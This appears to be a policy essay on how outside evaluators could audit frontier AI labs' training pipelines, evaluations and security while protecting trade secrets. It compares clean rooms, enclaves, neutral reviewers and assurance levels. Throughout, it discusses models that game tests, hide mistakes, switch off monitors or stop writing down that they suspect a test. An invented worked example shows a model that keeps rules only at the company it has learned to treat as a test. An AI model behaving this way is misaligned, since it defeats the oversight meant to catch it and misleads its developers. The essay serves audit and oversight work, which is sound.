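Once reviewers know that a grader can reward a model for switching off a monitor, they can write a program that checks for this fault. The lab could load all its graders and a large sample of scored attempts into an enclave, and the program would report only how many graders had the fault.

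But if another grader rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes from users, the program would not detect this. Someone reading the attempts might notice that the model had stopped mentioning failed tests, then check earlier checkpoints to see when this began and ask the engineers what had changed. Each step depends on the one before, so nobody could have written the full list of questions in advance. METR's staff at Anthropic could follow such leads because they could read internal documents and interview employees.

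An evaluator could put an AI model in the enclave to do some of this reading. The model could search millions of attempts for anything odd and choose what to examine next. Its report would then be the main danger, because a written explanation of a fault could easily include a training method short enough to remember. If the lab limited the report to a number or a category, the evaluator might not understand the fault well enough to judge it. Someone would have to read a full report before its release, so a person would again know any secret it contained.

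Even a simple count means little if the lab has withheld some of the evidence. If the lab had forty graders and loaded only the thirty-nine without faults, the enclave would correctly report that it had found no faults. Attestation shows that the approved program ran, not that the lab supplied everything it should have. A fingerprint of each grader, made when the lab first used it, would reveal any edits made before a review, but not a grader that the lab had never fingerprinted.

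Cryptographic proofs of a whole training run could eventually help by tying a finished model to the data and graders that produced it, but they are much less advanced than proofs of single responses. For one such system, the designers expect a usable prototype in about three years. Such a proof could show that a lab followed its stated procedure, but not that the procedure was safe.

Until then, people on site have to check that the evidence is complete. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the raw materials it bought with the products it sold and ask where the rest went. Reviewers at a lab could do something similar with computing power. If the lab's processors had run for 100 million hours in a quarter and the training and test runs it listed accounted for only 92 million, they could ask about the other 8 million. The lab might have an ordinary explanation, such as idle time or failed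 runs, but to check it, the reviewers would need to see the underlying records and know that nobody had altered them.

Labs should be careful about how many questions they allow, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A rival who could keep submitting new programs might narrow down a reward design without ever seeing it. Sometimes a single answer is enough. If a lab confirmed that it trained only every other layer for the first half of a run, it would reveal the whole method. The lab therefore needs to consider what each answer would reveal before approving the question, and to keep count of the questions it has already answered.

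An open search can also make later reviews less intrusive. The first lab would still have to let neutral staff read its files, but if they found a new kind of fault, they could describe it in general terms and write a program to detect it. Every other lab could then run the program in an enclave, much as the OPCW can look for a newly listed chemical at every plant it inspects.

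## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases differ in whom the host allows to read its secrets and in what the reader can do with the knowledge afterwards.

### Five differences between the cases

INPO's peers, SEMATECH's assignees and the accountants who reviewed other audit firms all returned to employers in the same industry, but none of them had free access to a competitor's most valuable methods. Utilities wanted good methods to spread, audit firms had few methods worth stealing, and SEMATECH's members kept their best processes out of the consortium. Courts do let a company's opponent inspect its most valuable code, but the Northern California template bars the opponent's employees from seeing it. So none of these cases is a precedent for letting a rival's engineers read a training pipeline and then return to their own lab.

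How much a reviewer can remember also matters. A few remembered steps of a chip-making process would have been of little use to a rival, but Jeffrey Wada could leak part of the PCAOB's inspection plans in one phone call. The best AI training methods are as easy to pass on as those plans were.

Hosts have found it easiest to protect their secrets when both sides knew the question beforehand. Blinded instruments at chemical plants and proofs of which model gave an answer depend on this. The INPO team at Point Beach and METR's staff at Anthropic had broader questions, so they had to look at a good deal of material before they could tell whether it mattered.

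In most of the cases, the owner of the secret largely decides what the public may read about it. INPO and the utility keep an evaluation private, and Anthropic could remove any non-public fact from METR's assessment. OpenAI accepted a narrower right with Apollo. In court, a company that wants to keep a document secret has to persuade a judge who has no stake in the decision.

The penalties for leaking have been uneven. KPMG paid $50 million, partly for other misconduct, but courts threw out all six criminal convictions, and xAI's suit against OpenAI failed. Employers can act much faster than courts. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. But a seconded reviewer's employer is the home lab, which would have gained from the leak. A neutral body has a stronger reason to punish its own staff, because labs would stop admitting them if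 it did not.

### The four designs and the three things to inspect

Either rivals or neutral staff could work in a clean room. The table assumes that neutral staff use it and see only what the host has loaded there. The rows for neutral staff without a clean room assume that they work inside the lab with nearly an employee's access.

| Material | Design | What it can establish | What it may leak |
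|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Seconded rivals | Whether graders reward bad behaviour, including faults nobody expected | Algorithmic insights, reward designs and news of failed experiments, straight to a competitor |
| Training pipeline | Neutral staff | The same, if their knowledge of training is up to date | The same secrets, through a new job or a careless remark at the next lab |
| Training pipeline | Clean room | The same, for the files the host has loaded | Methods short enough to remember |
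| Training pipeline | Summary evidence | Whether a known fault is present, if the data are complete | Little, unless a rival can combine many answers |
| Evaluations | Seconded rivals | Whether the lab tested hard enough and reported fairly | Scores of unreleased models, testing techniques and likely launch dates |
| Evaluations | Neutral staff | The same, with other labs for comparison | One lab's techniques, to the next lab they visit |
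| Evaluations | Clean room | Whether a published result holds up when reviewers repeat the test | Scores and techniques they remember |
| Evaluations | Summary evidence | What the lab says it found, or the result of a private test in an enclave | The scores |
| Security | Seconded rivals | Whether controls work in practice | Weak points, which are worth more to a thief than to a product team |
| Security | Neutral staff | The same, with other labs for comparison | Several labs' weak points, if a thief breaks into the review body |
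| Security | Clean room | Whether logs and network designs match the lab's policy | Weak points they remember |
| Security | Summary evidence | Whether paid specialists tested the defences, and what they concluded | Almost nothing |

The choice of review design matters most for the training pipeline. Staff seconded from rival labs and neutral staff can learn far more there than someone who reads only summaries, and what they learn is most valuable to a competitor.

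### One question under all four designs

Reviewers may want to know whether a training run rewarded a model for gaming its tests. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Models can recognise a test, which is part of the difficulty. Apollo Research (2026) lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning that they might be in one. Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to detect the problem, but Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding what they have noticed. Training can also teach a model to stop writing down its suspicions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing whether training may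 suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

The following lab is invented. It trains a model on two sets of office tasks. The safety tasks all take place at a fictional company called Alder Freight, and their grader deducts marks whenever the model breaks a rule. In the ordinary tasks, the grader checks only whether the model finishes the work, and breaking rules often helps. The model therefore scores highest overall by obeying the rules at Alder Freight and ignoring them everywhere else. Halfway through the run, the lab also starts to penalise reasoning that mentions tests, because staff find it distracting. The model still treats Alder Freight differently but no longer writes down why.

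An early checkpoint breaks the rules in 12% of its attempts at the safety tasks, whatever the company is called. The final model breaks them in 2% of attempts when the company is called Alder Freight, but in 14% when the same company has another name.

The run also contains a trade secret. The lab doubles the length of the model's tasks whenever the model passes 60% of them, which cuts the cost of training by a fifth.

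An engineer seconded from a rival lab would see the tasks, both graders, the scored attempts and the checkpoints, and would go home knowing the 60% rule. If the home lab had once made the same mistake, the engineer might spot the repeated company name on the first day and rerun the tasks under another name. But if the home lab also penalised talk of tests, the engineer might think the penalty normal and miss what it was hiding. The engineer would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the fault, or to play it down in the hope of a gentle review in return.

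Neutral staff could open the same files, though they might take longer to find the fault if none of them had worked on a training run recently. They could ask why the lab had added the penalty on reasoning, and its engineers might talk more freely to them than to a competitor. The neutral staff would also learn the 60% rule. They would have no model of their own to use it on, but one of them could mention it at the next lab or take it to a new job.

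A reviewer in a clean room could test for the cause by briefly training two copies of the early checkpoint, one as the lab did and the other with varied company names and a penalty for breaking rules in every task. If only the first copy learned to treat Alder Freight differently, the original tasks and graders would be the likely cause. The reviewer would miss anything the host had not loaded, such as a chat in which an engineer had already noticed the pattern. A clearance officer could release the finding that rule-breaking rose from 2% to 14% under another name and keep any note about the 60% rule in the room, although the reviewer would still remember the rule.

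Someone reading only summary evidence would see that rule-breaking in the safety tasks fell from 12% to 2% during the run and that mentions of tests fell almost to zero. These two encouraging charts would reveal nothing worth leaking, but they would also give the reader no reason to suspect that the model's behavior had not improved at any other company. Adding the 14% figure would have exposed the problem without risking disclosure of the 60% rule, and a reviewer who had seen the same fault elsewhere would know to ask for it.

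### Conclusions published without their evidence

If neutral staff found this fault and the lab let them publish the conclusion but redacted the experiment behind it, the public would have to trust their judgement, as it did with much of METR's Anthropic assessment.

In September 2026, Cotra argued for publishing the evidence. She thinks the science does not yet support the talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She concludes that evaluators would do more good by producing evidence, much as scientists do, than by checking the claims companies now make.

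Publication would help labs learn from one another and let scientists outside the industry help set standards. Those scientists gain less from fast progress, so they would probably put more weight on safety. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

Cotra accepts that limited staff and the need to protect intellectual property rule out complete openness. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

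Other critics share her concern. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but complains that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify the incidents. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. The signatories also want evaluators to be able to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would warn readers who cannot see the evidence that it can be interpreted in more than one way.

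Giving evaluators access does not by itself ensure useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure them now that key companies have promised access. The recent assessments show how access can fail to produce evidence. Anthropic dropped METR's check on how it divided its compute, and Apollo says OpenAI limited Apollo to one part of one model's training.

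The labs reply that some evidence would help malicious users or speed up competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Privacy rules also limit access to some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions.

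In the invented example, the lab could publish the experiment with the company's name and keep the 60% rule secret, because the evidence was separate from the secret. METR's assessment of Anthropic was a harder case because an estimate of algorithmic progress is both evidence and a secret. The labs' argument is strongest for this kind of evidence and much weaker for an experiment that shows only how a model misbehaved.

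When evidence must stay secret, a second team of evaluators could read it and reach its own conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence. Regular agreement would give readers more reason to trust a redacted report, although each additional evaluator is another person who could leak the evidence.

### Matching access to the strength of the claim

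Readers who cannot see the evidence can still learn how much of it the evaluators saw. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust, so they can make stronger claims.

| Level | Typical access | Example of a claim it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks with several versions of one system through an API, plus some internal information | Testers found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled testers can bring out |
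| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months of partial access to the internals of key systems, with internal documents, compute records and interviews across the company | The lab ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure | Faults in anything the auditors did not sample, and undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything | The lab has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
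| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The lab kept to a limit on compute, even allowing for attempts to evade it | New ways to cheat, and hardware that someone compromised before it arrived |

The proposal, published in January 2026, recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

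AAL-4 is designed for situations in which nobody trusts anybody, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, but some people thought this unlikely because of the fierce competition. A host would find it especially hard to punish a leak by a reviewer who had gone home to another country.

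Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A frontier lab's expected loss from a leak could easily exceed the cost of the audit. If an audit had a 1% chance of leaking a method worth $200 million to a competitor, the expected loss would be $2 million.

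The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 probably fall short of AAL-1, because neither company examined the other's internal documents. METR's 2026 work at Anthropic included the documents and interviews expected at AAL-2, but METR did not have access to the unreleased models.

An AAL-1 auditor investigating the Alder Freight run would rely largely on the lab's own statements about training, much like a reader of summary evidence. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the lab's tests and might notice the company's name, but they typically would not have access to the graders. Auditors would have authority to examine anything they want only at AAL-3, which the proposal describes as at least very difficult today.

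Yet in November OpenAI agreed to give METR records of training attempts from its largest reinforcement learning run. A lab can evidently give evaluators detailed access to one run without opening everything else. Evaluators can then make a strong claim about that run but only a weak one about the company. A single level cannot show this difference, so it helps that Brundage and colleagues also want every report to state its scope and exclusions.

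They would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. A lab that dropped a check on its compute would have to give a good reason or have the refusal counted against it in the report. Audit conclusions would also lapse under their proposal when the facts behind them change, so a finding about the Alder Freight model would need another look once the lab had retrained it.

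### Mixed teams

A mixed team would combine the independence of neutral staff with the up-to-date knowledge of engineers seconded from rival labs. The neutral staff would see the host's methods, while the seconded engineers would advise on shared practice and answer questions that didn't identify the host. This design is an inference from the cases, and no group of AI labs appears to have tried it.

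The closest published suggestion comes from Brundage and colleagues. They propose that people who recently left a frontier lab could work as subcontractors if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. Each would have a very specific technical task and work under a lead auditor with no direct financial stake in the host. Neutral bodies already recruit from the labs. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies. An engineer on loan would have an even closer tie to a lab, which is a reason to keep that engineer away from the host's files.

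*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants public, standardised testing tools, built where the work is happening. Seconded engineers could help write such tools without seeing any host's secrets.

The engineers could also help neutral staff with findings they do not understand. If the staff discovered the penalty on reasoning that mentions tests and could not tell whether it was harmless, they could ask a panel of engineers what such a penalty might hide and how to check. One engineer might suggest changing the names in the safety tasks. The neutral staff would run that experiment themselves, and the panel would never see the tasks, the graders or the 60% rule.

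The panel learns even from a stripped question that some lab may be using such a penalty. If the panel had one engineer from each of four labs, including the host, each of the other three engineers could rule out their own lab and would have a one-in-three chance of guessing the host. If half of all questions came from a practice pipeline with planted faults, the chance that a question concerned a real lab and the guess was right would fall to one in six (1/2 × 1/3). The host could check the wording of each question for secrets before it went out, as long as the host could not veto the subject.

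The engineers' advice could be biased. An engineer might withhold the best way to find a fault because their home lab considers it secret, or might recommend whatever the home lab already does. Neutral staff could reduce this bias by asking the engineers separately and comparing their answers.

Engineers who saw only questions stripped of proprietary details would also be easier to recruit. They would learn too little about the host lab to need a long ban on related work, so they could return to their usual jobs at their home lab the next day.

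The arrangement still depends on the neutral staff noticing that something is odd. If they saw nothing strange in a set of tasks that all took place at Alder Freight, they would never put the question to the panel. The engineers could test whether the staff's knowledge was still current by planting new faults in the practice pipeline every few months and recording how many the staff found. If the number fell from eight out of ten to four, the review body would know that it needed to retrain the staff or hire people with more recent experience.
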